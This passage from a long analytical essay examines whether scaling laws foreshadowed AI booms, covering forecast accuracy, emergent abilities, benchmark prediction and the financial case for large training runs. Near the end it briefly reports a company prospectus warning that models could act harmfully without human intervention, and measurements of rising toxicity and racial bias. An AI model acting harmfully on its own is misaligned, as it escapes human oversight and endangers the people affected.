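The ceiling depended on the training recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in one layer of the network raised the fitted ceiling, A, from 52 to 61 per cent. Some recipes that led at small budgets fell behind at larger ones. A forecaster who fitted this curve to one company's method in 2024 could therefore have badly underestimated what another method would achieve.

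Newer studies have not settled how general these laws are. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the reliability of such forecasts varies with the mixture of training problems and the subject of the test. Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied two video games instead of language models. The average game score was hard to extrapolate, but an Elo rating rose predictably with compute. They used their laws to plan a run with 100 times the compute and set a record of 54 per cent on one game, Craftax. But over a short range of compute budgets in Craftax, the best model size moved against the smooth overall trend. Partly for this reason, they argue that scaling laws need not exist for every reinforcement learning problem.

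If only a fitted law for training reasoning models counts, the law came 13 months after the boom began. One of two arguments for an earlier date is that Jones had already measured the value of extra compute at the time of use. In Hex, ten times the training compute could replace about 15 times the compute spent on search during play. Jones published this 41 months before o1, anticipating OpenAI's second chart. But Hex has fixed rules, and a program can search small boards exhaustively. Few readers in 2021 could have known that the trade-off would carry over to written reasoning.

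The second argument is that reasoning models are language models, so the laws of 2020 already covered them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) supports this with experiments in which a lower loss on ordinary text strongly predicted better performance after reinforcement learning. The loss predicted performance after reinforcement learning more closely than performance before it. Cheng and colleagues add that their model mostly used strategies it already had. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, only about 13 per cent of its answers used an approach that did not appear in 16 attempts by the original model at the same question.

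Both results suggest that the older laws partly explain why reinforcement learning worked so well on large language models, though the laws were less useful for forecasting it. The link between text loss and later reasoning became public in July 2026, almost two years after o1, and no curve for text loss could have shown when someone would find a training method that used that link.

### Mathematics

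Henighan and colleagues included a scaling law for mathematics in their October 2020 paper on images and video, almost four years before o1. The early date doesn't make it a successful forecast, because the law described short exercises and a training method quite different from the one that later produced the boom.

They used a program that generates unlimited exercises in subjects such as arithmetic, algebra, calculus and probability. The models read each exercise one character at a time, and only the characters of the answer counted towards the loss. A setting controlled the difficulty. Training used levels 3 to 10, and the tests went up to level 19. For problems harder than the training set, the published compute law multiplies out to:

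L = 0.14 + 0.150 × C^−0.17

C is in petaflop-days and L in nats per character. Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss for mathematics by 32 per cent, more than in the same paper's laws for video or 32×32-pixel images. A forecast based on steepness alone would have favoured mathematics over both.

The fit against compute gave a loss floor of 0.14, but the true floor should be zero because an arithmetic exercise has one right answer. A loss of 0.14 means that the model typically gives the right character a probability of 87 per cent, or about 50 per cent for a whole answer of five characters. Taken literally, the formula implied that these models would keep failing at hard problems even with unlimited compute. The estimate may be unreliable, though, because a second fit, against model size, gave a floor of 0.28, and a setting used in training may have distorted the compute curve.

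Henighan and colleagues found that larger models did better on the harder problems, but only because they were better at the kind of problem they had trained on. Models of different sizes that had reached the same training loss performed almost identically on the harder problems, and performance fell smoothly as difficulty increased. These results gave little reason to expect that scale alone would lead to original mathematics.

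Progress then came from large language models and from reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions, as with o1, and it continued well past school competitions. When the research group Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In September 2026 the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version.

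Whether the 2020 law gets credit for forecasting the boom depends on when the boom began and how strict the test is. If the boom began with o1, the law preceded it by 47 months, within the five-year deadline suggested earlier. If it began with the rise in FrontierMath scores after July 2025, the law preceded it by at least 57 months and may have missed the deadline. Under a stricter test that requires the law to describe the method behind the boom, it gets no credit on either date.

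The law showed correctly that transformers could learn mathematics and that they improved predictably with scale. This was useful to know in 2020, when many people doubted that a text predictor could calculate at all. But the law did not indicate that models would progress from exercises to research problems, and the accompanying analysis of harder problems suggested they would not.

### Compound's survey of scaling papers

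Individual cases can be misleading. Compound comes closest to a broad comparison of scaling laws, drawing on nearly 80 papers. It reports that making a model ten times larger brings an expected gain of 32 per cent in language and image generation, and 15 per cent in robotics, biology and world models (models that simulate an environment). At those rates, a model in the second group must be made about 100 times larger to match the gain from a tenfold increase in the first, because two gains of 15 per cent compound to about 32 per cent.

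Compound concludes that language and image generation are the only fields where scaling has been robust enough to transform an industry. If steeper scaling laws do tend to accompany booms, a forecaster should consider a law's exponent as well as whether the law exists.

The averages are hard to interpret, because Compound does not explain how it put different measures on one scale. In Henighan and colleagues' law for language, a tenfold increase in model size lowers the whole loss by 15 per cent, equal to Compound's average for the weaker fields. In their law for mathematics, the same increase lowers the reducible loss by 31 per cent, close to Compound's average for the stronger fields. A field can therefore move from one group to the other because its researchers subtracted the irreducible loss. Baidu's results, in which language had the flattest curves, are another reason for caution.

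Compound attributes part of the gap to the number of independent directions in which the data vary. It estimates about 10 for language and at least 40 for robotics, and argues that fewer dimensions mean faster scaling. However, Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 for language models, so such estimates depend heavily on the method. Proteins also complicate the explanation, because Compound estimates only 6 to 12 dimensions for a typical protein family and uses this to explain why protein models stop improving early. Low dimension can therefore mean that a model improves quickly with scale, or that it soon has nothing left to learn.

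Compound also has money at stake. The essay names three companies in Compound's portfolio: Wayve, which builds self-driving systems, Runway, which generates video, and Achira, which models molecules. The low figure for world models does not favor Wayve or Runway, which makes it somewhat more credible. But the essay's broader argument, that careful choices about data and goals matter more than size, suits Compound, which invests in young companies that cannot outspend the largest laboratories.

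### All the domains together

The table dates each law by its first clear publication and each boom by its most defensible starting date. It leaves out robotics, where the outcome is still open. It also leaves out translation and speech recognition, which were already in wide use when Baidu published laws for them in 2017.

| Domain | Law | Boom | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | December 2017 | 2012 | Law about five years late |
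| Go | April 2021, for Hex | March 2016 | Law about five years late |
| Protein structure | None found | 2020 | Boom without a law |
| Language | January 2020 | About May 2021 | Law 16 months earlier |
| Image generation | October 2020 | August 2022 | Law 22 months earlier, for another method |
| Video generation | October 2020 | February 2024 | Law 40 months earlier, for another method |
| Mathematics | October 2020 | September 2024 | Law 47 months earlier, for another method and easier problems |
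| Reasoning models | October 2025 | September 2024 | Law 13 months late, unless older laws count |
| Hex and similar games | April 2021 | None | Law without a boom |
| Protein language models | May 2022 | Disputed | Law, but little gain from much larger models |
| DNA and single-cell models | No clear date | None from scale | Cannot be classified |

Among these cases, AlphaFold shows most clearly that a boom can happen without a published scaling law, while Hex shows that finding such a law does not guarantee a boom.

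These cases are not enough to measure how much a scaling law raises the probability of a boom. Of the eight domains with a clear boom, four had a law first if a law for any method counts. If the law must describe the method that succeeded, language is the only firm case, and image generation is a weak second one. Even if the eight domains were independent and chosen at random, four out of eight would be compatible with a true share of booms preceded by a law anywhere from about 16 to 84 per cent.

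The cases are neither independent nor randomly chosen. The laws for image generation, video and mathematics come from a single paper. The release of o1 counts as a success for the mathematics law but a failure for laws about reasoning models, so the result depends on where someone draws the boundary between domains. The choice of cases also favours well-known successes and disappointments.

Bayes' rule also requires the share of domains without a boom that had a law, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. If that share is one in ten, the fact that four of the eight booms had a law would mean that a new law multiplies the odds of a boom by five. If it is half, a new law would carry no information about whether a boom will follow. The table doesn't show which is right, because nobody has a reason to write about a domain with neither a law nor a boom. Compound's survey has the same gap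 because it started from papers about scaling laws.

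## How well small training runs forecast large ones

A scaling law can be an early sign of a boom only if it correctly forecasts results for models that nobody has trained yet. Researchers have accurately forecast a larger model's loss from runs with a ten-thousandth of the compute. Forecasts of scores on particular tasks have worked for some tasks and failed for others, and no scaling law directly predicts how useful people will find a model.

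### Forecasting the loss

The best-known test is GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that a run of that size is too expensive to tune by trial and error, so the company wanted training methods that behaved the same way at every scale. Its researchers fitted a power law with a floor, L(C) = aC^b + c, to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and without using its partial results, they forecast its final loss on OpenAI's own code, which they had kept out of the training data. The forecast was very close to the actual final loss.

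A factor of 10,000 is a long extrapolation, but OpenAI controlled every run and used the same methods throughout, advantages that an outside forecaster lacks. It did not publish GPT-4's size or compute, so nobody else can repeat the calculation. Companies are also more likely to publish a forecast that worked than one that failed.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta chose the size of its largest Llama 3 model. Its researchers trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on compute budgets of up to 10^22 operations and found the best model size for each budget. They then extended the trend to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 3,800 times their largest test budget. The trend predicted that the best model would have 402 billion parameters and be trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, and they trained one with 405 billion parameters. This did not really test the forecast, because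 they never trained models of other sizes on the full budget. But as budgets grew, the loss varied less around the best size, so a moderate error in the predicted size would have raised the loss only slightly.

### Errors in the fitted curve

Even well-known fits contain mistakes. Besiroglu and colleagues explain that the search for Chinchilla's constants stopped too early because Hoffmann's team averaged the mismatch between the fit and the data points instead of summing it. The average was so small that the program treated the search as finished.

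The same fault made the results look far too precise. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the best model size grows as compute raised to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. The range Besiroglu's team found was about 50 times wider. Hoffmann's team also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the part of the loss due to limited data by about 13 per cent for a dataset of 100 billion tokens.

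Faulty constants in a scaling law can badly mislead anyone planning a training run. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the original constants imply training a smaller model on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20. The error didn't affect Chinchilla because DeepMind used the figure of about 20, which two other methods had also given.

Researchers still disagree about why OpenAI's 2020 advice on model size was wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind blamed the learning-rate schedule. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), by Lourie, Cho and colleagues, Porian and colleagues later pointed to other choices, including whether to count the parameters that store the vocabulary and whether to tune the settings separately for each model size. These choices matter most in small models. In Lourie and colleagues' own experiments, the way of counting parameters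 made little difference. Lowering the learning rate properly by the end of each run cut the squared error of the forecast by 98 per cent, which fits DeepMind's explanation better.

A 2025 survey by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer found many published scaling laws hard to reproduce, and judged laws based on models with 100 million parameters or fewer to be unreliable. Lourie and colleagues argue that laws based on such small models can be reliable if researchers tune the models well enough. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the forecasts on models of up to 268 million. At each size, they tried random combinations of settings such as the learning rate. With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 the points were still too scattered. A law appeared with 64 combinations, but its forecasts were accurate only with 256.

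Good settings are rarer in small models. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 per cent of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Four random attempts would all miss that range 72 per cent of the time at the smaller size and 27 per cent at the larger. If a team tunes its smallest models badly, their loss will be too high, and the gains from scale will look larger than they are. A thorough search is practical at 4 million parameters, since a single run with 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs at that size.

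Long extrapolations are risky even with careful tuning. Lourie and colleagues independently fitted several curves, each based on 128 runs at sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes, mainly because their estimates of the irreducible loss differed. The further a forecast extends, the more it depends on that estimate, and small models' losses are too far above the irreducible loss to determine its value.

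This problem can change a practical decision. Lourie and colleagues compared two designs that differ in where they place the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a manageable range. One design scaled better over the sizes they tested. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, the extended curves crossed, and the other design appeared better at very large sizes. When they assumed a shared floor, the first design stayed ahead. Forecasts for the largest model they tested were about equally accurate under both assumptions, so they could not tell from the experiments which assumption was right.

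Even an accurate fit forecasts poorly if the curve changes slope beyond the measured range. In 2023, Caballero and colleagues proposed "broken" scaling laws, which join stretches with different slopes, but a forecaster with data from only one side of a bend cannot determine the slope on the other. The more flexible formula also did worse than a simple S-shaped curve on six of ten standard benchmarks when Hu and colleagues used it to convert loss into scores.

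### How a smooth loss can hide a sudden gain

The loss is an average over a large amount of text, and any one task accounts for a tiny share of it, so performance on a single task can be hard to predict even when the forecast of the loss is correct. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a season.

Tests of the small versions of GPT-3 gave little reason to expect that the largest could add three-digit numbers. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters gave the right answer less than 1 per cent of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was right 8 per cent of the time, and the full model, with 175 billion, was right 80 per cent of the time. DeepMind's Gopher made a similar jump on the MMLU exam questions. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, when guessing would score 25, and the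 full model scored 60.

Part of the jump in addition accuracy may come from how answers are scored, because an answer counts only if every digit is right. The table shows how often a three-digit answer would be fully correct if a model had the same independent chance of getting each digit right.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole sum right |
|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 0.8 per cent |
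| 43 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 34 per cent |
| 93 per cent | 80 per cent |

The chances in the left column are invented, but they show how gradual progress on single digits could produce scores like GPT-3's.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, which they call emergent. In a typical case, models do no better than guessing up to a certain scale and then improve sharply, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the improvement.

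One of their examples shows how easily people can misread a lack of improvement as models grow. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, even at full size. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design or training objective was at fault and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later scored above chance without such a change, using about five times as much compute as GPT-3 or Chinchilla.

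The amount of training at which an ability appears also differs between models, so a threshold measured on one company's models is a poor guide to another's. GPT-3 became able to do simple arithmetic at about 2 × 10^22 training operations, but Google's LaMDA needed about 10^23.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the apparent jumps depend on how researchers score the tests. Quanta Magazine reports that when they gave partial credit on addition problems, accuracy rose steadily with model size instead of jumping.

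Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six emergent tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved in small models while scores stayed near chance. But they could not use this improvement to predict the scale at which scores would rise. They also noted that scores jump suddenly even on tests where the model only chooses between fixed answers, so a lack of partial credit cannot be the whole explanation.

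Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that models with the same training loss did equally well on a range of tasks, whatever their size, as long as they shared a design and a source of training text. On some tasks, however, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even under scoring methods that can register gradual progress.

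A forecaster who counted correct digits could have predicted GPT-3's ability to add, but Schaeffer and colleagues chose that measure after the jump was known. Partial credit is also little use to someone who needs a correct total. Forecasters have reason to look for gradual progress in small models, but a lack of it does not show that larger models will fail. A flat overall score can also hide changes that cancel out. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tasks where, as models grow, scores on questions of one difficulty fall and then rise while scores on others rise and then fall.

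### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of long answers, but their scores are still hard to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues investigated this with five model families and twelve benchmarks. They followed each question separately through the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score.

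On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, out of all the text it could write, closely followed training compute for about 90 per cent of the questions (a correlation above 0.75). When the scoring compared the correct answer with the other listed choices, only about 40 per cent of the questions followed compute as closely. Reducing the result to right or wrong weakened the link further.

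Suppose a small model answering a multiple-choice question gives the correct answer a probability of 2 per cent and a wrong answer 1 per cent. The rest goes to text not among the choices. A larger model gives the two answers 6 and 8 per cent. It is three times as likely as the small model to write the correct answer, but it gets the question wrong because it gives the wrong answer a higher probability.

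Forecasting the score therefore also requires forecasting how the wrong answers change with scale. Schaeffer and colleagues think that laws for wrong answers might be possible. They found that even a more gradual score, the Brier score, which accounts for the probability a model gives to each choice, did not restore the lost link with compute. This limits the usefulness of the 2023 argument about emergence, since changing the score can make a jump look smoother without making it easier to predict.

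### Attempts to forecast task scores

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, before the training run had finished. It used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and fitted this formula:

−(average of log(pass rate)) = α × C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of attempts in which the model solves a problem. Like the loss, the left side of the equation gets smaller as the model improves. For a problem that the model solves 10 per cent of the time, the left side is 2.30. If extra compute halves that value to 1.15, the pass rate rises to 32 per cent.

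OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. The company left out the 15 hardest problems because a very low pass rate is difficult or impossible to measure. This is a serious gap, because forecasters most want to know when a model will be able to do things that smaller models almost never manage.

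OpenAI also gave an example of a trend that reversed. The Hindsight Neglect task tests whether a model judges a past bet by the odds at the time or by how it turned out. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did much better, so anyone extending the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted that it would do worse.

Meta forecast Llama 3's benchmark scores in two steps. Its researchers first used small training runs to relate training compute to the probability a model assigned to the correct answer. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts this probability into the share of questions answered correctly. On ARC Challenge, the forecast was only slightly below the final model's score. But the second step also relied on results from Llama 2, an earlier family that included models trained with more compute than the small runs. A company working in a new field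 may have no such models to use.

Outsiders rarely have the money to train their own series of models, but they can study those that others have released. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto fitted "observational scaling laws" to about 100 public models. Their method combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a measure of general ability, then uses an S-shaped curve to convert that measure into a score on a particular task. General ability rises predictably with compute within a family of models, but each family needs its own curve because some developers get more ability from the same compute than others.

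Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) note that the general measure explains around 80 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores. But it cannot forecast a new model family's scores until someone has tested several of its models. Extending an existing family's curve also ignores improvements in training methods, so it would tend to underestimate future models.

Scaling laws often fail to predict performance on individual tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. On only 18 of them (39 per cent) did scores improve smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to forecast.

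The results also depended on how researchers ran the tests. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, followed a clean law in one study but rose and fell in another that used fewer answer choices. Some apparent failures arise because the models are too similar. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study but did in another that covered a wider range of losses. The figure of 39 per cent therefore applies to one collection of tasks and models and is not a general failure rate. Averages are easier to predict. Pimpale and colleagues cite work by Owen, who could forecast the overall score on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, but not the scores on individual tasks.

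Loss predicts ability better when models are trained on the same text. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues found that models with equal loss had similar scores on several easy tests, even when their designs differed. This relationship no longer holds when the training text changes, and laboratories often change it. Meta attributes Llama 3's improvement over its predecessors mainly to better and more varied data, along with greater scale.

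Hu and colleagues replaced the fixed formula with a neural network that learns how scores develop during training. They trained it on records of 144 training runs, each tested on 66 tasks. The network takes a model's scores from the first fifth of a run, along with the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens, and predicts the remaining scores. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve, even though the researchers supplied the curve with the true future loss. The network was also right 77 per cent of the time about which of two models would finish ahead.

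This tool has a narrower use than OpenAI's forecasts did. It can help a laboratory decide whether to continue a run, but only after a fifth of the run is complete. The network was trained on runs of models with at most 1 billion parameters, though it also did better than the fixed formulas on unfamiliar models with up to 12 billion. Nobody has shown that it works at the scale of the largest models.

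### From scores to usefulness

A benchmark score is only a rough guide to usefulness, partly because the same model can perform very differently with different tools. Pimpale and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. It fixed about 33 per cent with simple tools, while the best public system known to use the same model fixed 62.2 per cent. A scaling law based on training compute could not have predicted this difference, because the training compute was the same.

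People also find uses for a model that its developer did not plan. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-play game built on GPT-3, which players found they could get to discuss any subject. Developers can't forecast a score for a use that nobody has thought of, and a company may release a model without knowing most of what it can do.

Ganguli and colleagues tried to connect scale with economic value in one case. They tested language models of increasing size as recommendation systems, which online businesses use. Larger models did better, with very little special preparation. The experiment shows that a forecaster who has chosen an application can sometimes measure a commercially relevant ability directly. It does not show how much a business would pay for that ability, or whether a cheaper specialised system would do the job better.

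### How published forecasts turned out

In December 2020, Lukas Finnveden used GPT-3's results to extrapolate future models' scores on several language tests, including Winograd, which asks what a pronoun refers to. His scaling-law forecast, which related performance to compute, correctly predicted that scores would rise. On WinoGrande, a larger test of the same kind, GPT-3.5 scored 81.6 per cent and GPT-4 scored 87.5 per cent. The predicted rate of improvement is harder to check because OpenAI did not publish how much compute it used for GPT-4.

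Pimpale and colleagues compared forecasting methods on 38 models whose scores were already known. They fitted each method to older models and used it to predict how well the best of the newer ones would score. Some methods first predicted a general measure of ability, either an Elo rating based on people's choices between pairs of answers or the common factor in benchmark scores. The table shows the typical error in percentage points.

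| Method | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the score directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Predict the Elo rating first | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Predict the common factor first | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two most accurate methods used a model's release date instead of its compute. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the date reflects both growing compute and better training methods, while a law based on compute reflects only the growth in compute. The comparison is rough, because few models were the best of their time and some test periods lasted only two months.

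In February 2025, the same team forecast benchmark scores for January 2026 from release dates and Elo ratings, without using a scaling law for loss or compute. For models with the best available tools, they predicted 87 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 66 per cent on Cybench, a set of computer-security exercises. For models with simple tools, they predicted 54 and 55 per cent on the same tests. They warned that these figures might be too low, because most of their data predated reasoning models like o1.

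The warning was justified for Cybench. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a best score of 82 per cent at the end of 2025, 16 points above even the higher forecast. The article evaluates a separate survey, whose median forecast for Cybench was lower still, at 62 per cent. The survey was about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, and fairly close on SWE-bench Verified. On FrontierMath, its median forecast was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7 per cent.

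Forecasts that covered more of 2026 were less accurate. The writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own estimates of what existing trends implied for the end of 2026 were also too low.

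The predictions Todd reviewed were mostly personal judgements or extensions of recent trends, although company leaders may also have drawn on unpublished scaling curves. The errors in these predictions therefore do not show that scaling laws failed. But a scaling law for text loss would probably not have corrected them, because it covers only one of the four sources of progress Todd had identified, initial training on large datasets. The other three were reinforcement learning, more compute at the time of use, and better software around AI agents. All four continued to produce gains.

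## Why a scaling law may lower the risk of a large training run

A company about to spend $100 million on one training run can use a scaling law to predict the model's loss. The prediction doesn't show what the model will be able to do, but it can expose some expensive failures before the company pays for them. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues argued that scaling laws therefore "de-risk" investment in large models. Their argument applies well to the risk that a larger model will fail to improve, but much less to the risk that nobody will pay for the improvement.

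### From a known cost to a known return

Ganguli and colleagues contrast large training runs with speculative research, where a company commits an open-ended sum for an uncertain return. With a scaling law, they write, "a predictable amount can be invested for a relatively predictable return". Predictability matters more as runs become more expensive. A graduate student trained AlexNet on one desktop computer for a few thousand dollars, and at that price a laboratory can just try an idea. GPT-3 cost an estimated several million dollars, so somebody had to justify the expense in advance.

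A developer can estimate the cost of a training run before starting it. At six operations per parameter for each token, training Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens required about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, each dollar buys about 7 × 10^17 operations, and the run costs around $800,000. This estimate excludes salaries, data and failed attempts.

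The developer must also be able to forecast the loss. There is good evidence that this is possible, including OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, and the test runs use little compute compared with the final one. A hundred runs at Meta's largest test budget for Llama 3 would have used less than 3 per cent of the compute budget to which Meta extrapolated the trend.

The third premise, that a lower loss brings more valuable abilities, holds only on average. Ganguli and colleagues accept that nobody can predict which search queries a better model will improve, or which applications will succeed, but they argue that a business can still profit from the average. That is reasonable for a search engine, which handles a huge variety of queries and can tolerate getting worse at a few of them. A company that sells one narrow product, such as a tool for checking contracts, can't rely on the average, because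 its single task may be one of the many whose scores do not follow the loss.

If all three premises hold, a developer knows roughly how much improvement a given sum will buy. To calculate the return, the developer also has to know what that improvement is worth. Ganguli and colleagues say the return can be calculated when some economically valuable output improves smoothly as the loss falls. They also name scientific curiosity and prestige as reasons to build large models, so a company may build one without doing this calculation.

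### How developers use the curves

Ganguli and colleagues list five uses of scaling laws. Developers can estimate the lowest loss they can reach with a fixed compute budget, which helps them forecast costs and divide up resources. They can judge whether larger models might have abilities that smaller ones lack, although forecasts of particular abilities have a poor record. They can also test whether a new design or better settings still help as models grow. If the advantage disappears at larger sizes, staff can work on scaling instead.

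Scaling laws also help with debugging. If a bigger model does no better than a smaller one, its developers know to look for faults that get worse with scale, such as rounding errors, bad data or failing hardware. Scaling laws also let developers compare models of different sizes fairly. If another laboratory's new method improves performance as much as a 10 per cent increase in model size, a developer can either copy the method or build a slightly larger model.

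A scaling law may save the most money in debugging, because a developer can compare the actual loss with the forecast during a run. Stopping a faulty $100 million run after spending a fifth of its budget saves $80 million.

### A curve that advised against spending

A forecast can also save money by showing that a project is not worth attempting. Ganguli and colleagues, for example, tested language models as recommendation systems. They used MovieLens, a public dataset of a million ratings, from 1 to 5, of about 4,000 films by about 6,000 people. The model used a person's age, gender, occupation and up to 500 of their earlier ratings to predict how they would rate another film.

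The table shows the error in rating points, measured as the root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 1.91 |
| Smallest language model | 1.06 |
| Average rating of each film | 0.98 |
| Largest language model | 0.94 |
| Best specialised system | 0.82 |

The largest language model did better than a method that ignores personal taste. But when Ganguli and colleagues extended the curve, it reached the specialised system's error only at 800 trillion parameters, about 4,600 times the size of GPT-3. Training such a model on even the same amount of text as GPT-3 would have cost well over $10 billion at the prices of the time. The researchers concluded that companies were unlikely to use language models this way for several years, and that doing so might not be worth the cost even then.

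The figure of 800 trillion parameters is unreliable because it comes from extending a curve for a single task thousands of times beyond the models tested, but the decision does not depend on its accuracy. If the true figure were a hundred times smaller, the model would still have needed 8 trillion parameters, about 15 times as many as the largest language model listed.

The curve also applied to only one method. Ganguli and colleagues point out that a model trained specifically on film ratings might have been worth the expense. A company that assumed the result held for all language models could have abandoned a good product.

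### An invented investment

A hypothetical example shows how much a forecast can be worth. A company is considering a $100 million training run that will return $300 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It thinks the chance of success is 40 per cent. The run has an expected gain of $20 million (40 per cent of $300 million, minus the cost), but also a 60 per cent chance of losing the $100 million.

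Now suppose that the company can first spend $2 million on small pilot runs and fit a scaling law to the results. The forecast is right 90 per cent of the time, both when the large run would succeed and when it would fail. The company goes ahead only if the forecast is favourable.

Out of 100 such projects, 40 would succeed and 60 would fail. Based on the pilots, the company approves 36 of the 40 and 6 of the 60. It therefore pays $4.2 billion for 42 large runs and $200 million for pilots, and receives $10.8 billion. The gain is $6.4 billion, or $64 million per project, and only 6 of the 100 projects lose the $100 million. The company also misses 4 projects that would have succeeded, because of their pilot results.

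The example so far assumes that a model that works always finds buyers. Suppose instead that there is enough demand only half the time, and that the pilots don't help predict it. Only 18 of the 36 good models now make money. The company still spends $4.4 billion but receives $5.4 billion, an average gain of $10 million per project. Twenty-four of the 100 projects lose the $100 million.

| | Expected gain | Chance of losing the $100 million |
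|---|---|---|
| No pilots, certain demand | $20 million | 60 per cent |
| Pilots, certain demand | $64 million | 6 per cent |
| No pilots, 50 per cent chance of demand | −$40 million | 80 per cent |
| Pilots, 50 per cent chance of demand | $10 million | 24 per cent |

The pilots are still useful when demand is uncertain, because the project would not be worth starting without them. But more than half of the runs that follow a favourable pilot now lose money. If the pilots' forecasts were right 80 per cent of the time instead of 90, the expected gain would fall from $10 million to $2 million.

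Perfect pilots would raise the expected gain from $10 million to $18 million. A free and perfect test of demand, combined with the original pilots, would raise it to $31 million. A company in this position should therefore spend on researching demand before it spends on improving its pilots.

### Risks that remain

A scaling law mainly reduces technical and planning risks. A developer who uses one is less likely to choose the wrong model size, pay for a design whose advantage disappears with scale, or discover only at the end that a run has gone wrong. Other risks still remain, including weak demand, competition, and harm caused by the model.

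The last of these can grow with scale. Ganguli and colleagues gave models of different sizes 1,000 pieces of text from the internet, half of them toxic, and collected 25 responses to each. The toxicity of the responses rose steadily with model size. A developer could have fitted a curve to this rise, but only after deciding to measure toxicity.

Other harms are harder to anticipate because they come from uses that the developer never intended. Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants would offend again, though they think nobody should use such models for this. Accuracy rose with model size to 63 per cent, close to the 66 per cent of a commercial system that courts use. When the description included the defendant's race, the largest model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.2 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones.

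Anthropic's 2026 prospectus, the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes some of these risks at a much larger scale. Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not have helped an investor price them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned that models could act harmfully without human intervention, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. The company also described its dispute with the Pentagon, which labelled Anthropic a national security risk after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models.

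### Whether companies and investors acted on the argument

Several people at AI companies have said that predictability helps them raise or spend money. In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), Samuel Bowman, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, called scaling laws a powerful tool for driving investment because they let research teams propose projects costing many millions of dollars and be reasonably confident of producing something valuable.

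Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has linked the company's spending to scaling more directly. In his essay *The Intelligence Age*, as quoted in a page of notes with the same title, he wrote that deep learning "got predictably better with scale, and we dedicated increasing resources to it". In *Three Observations*, from February 2025, he wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that it appears possible to spend "arbitrary amounts of money" and get continuous, predictable gains.

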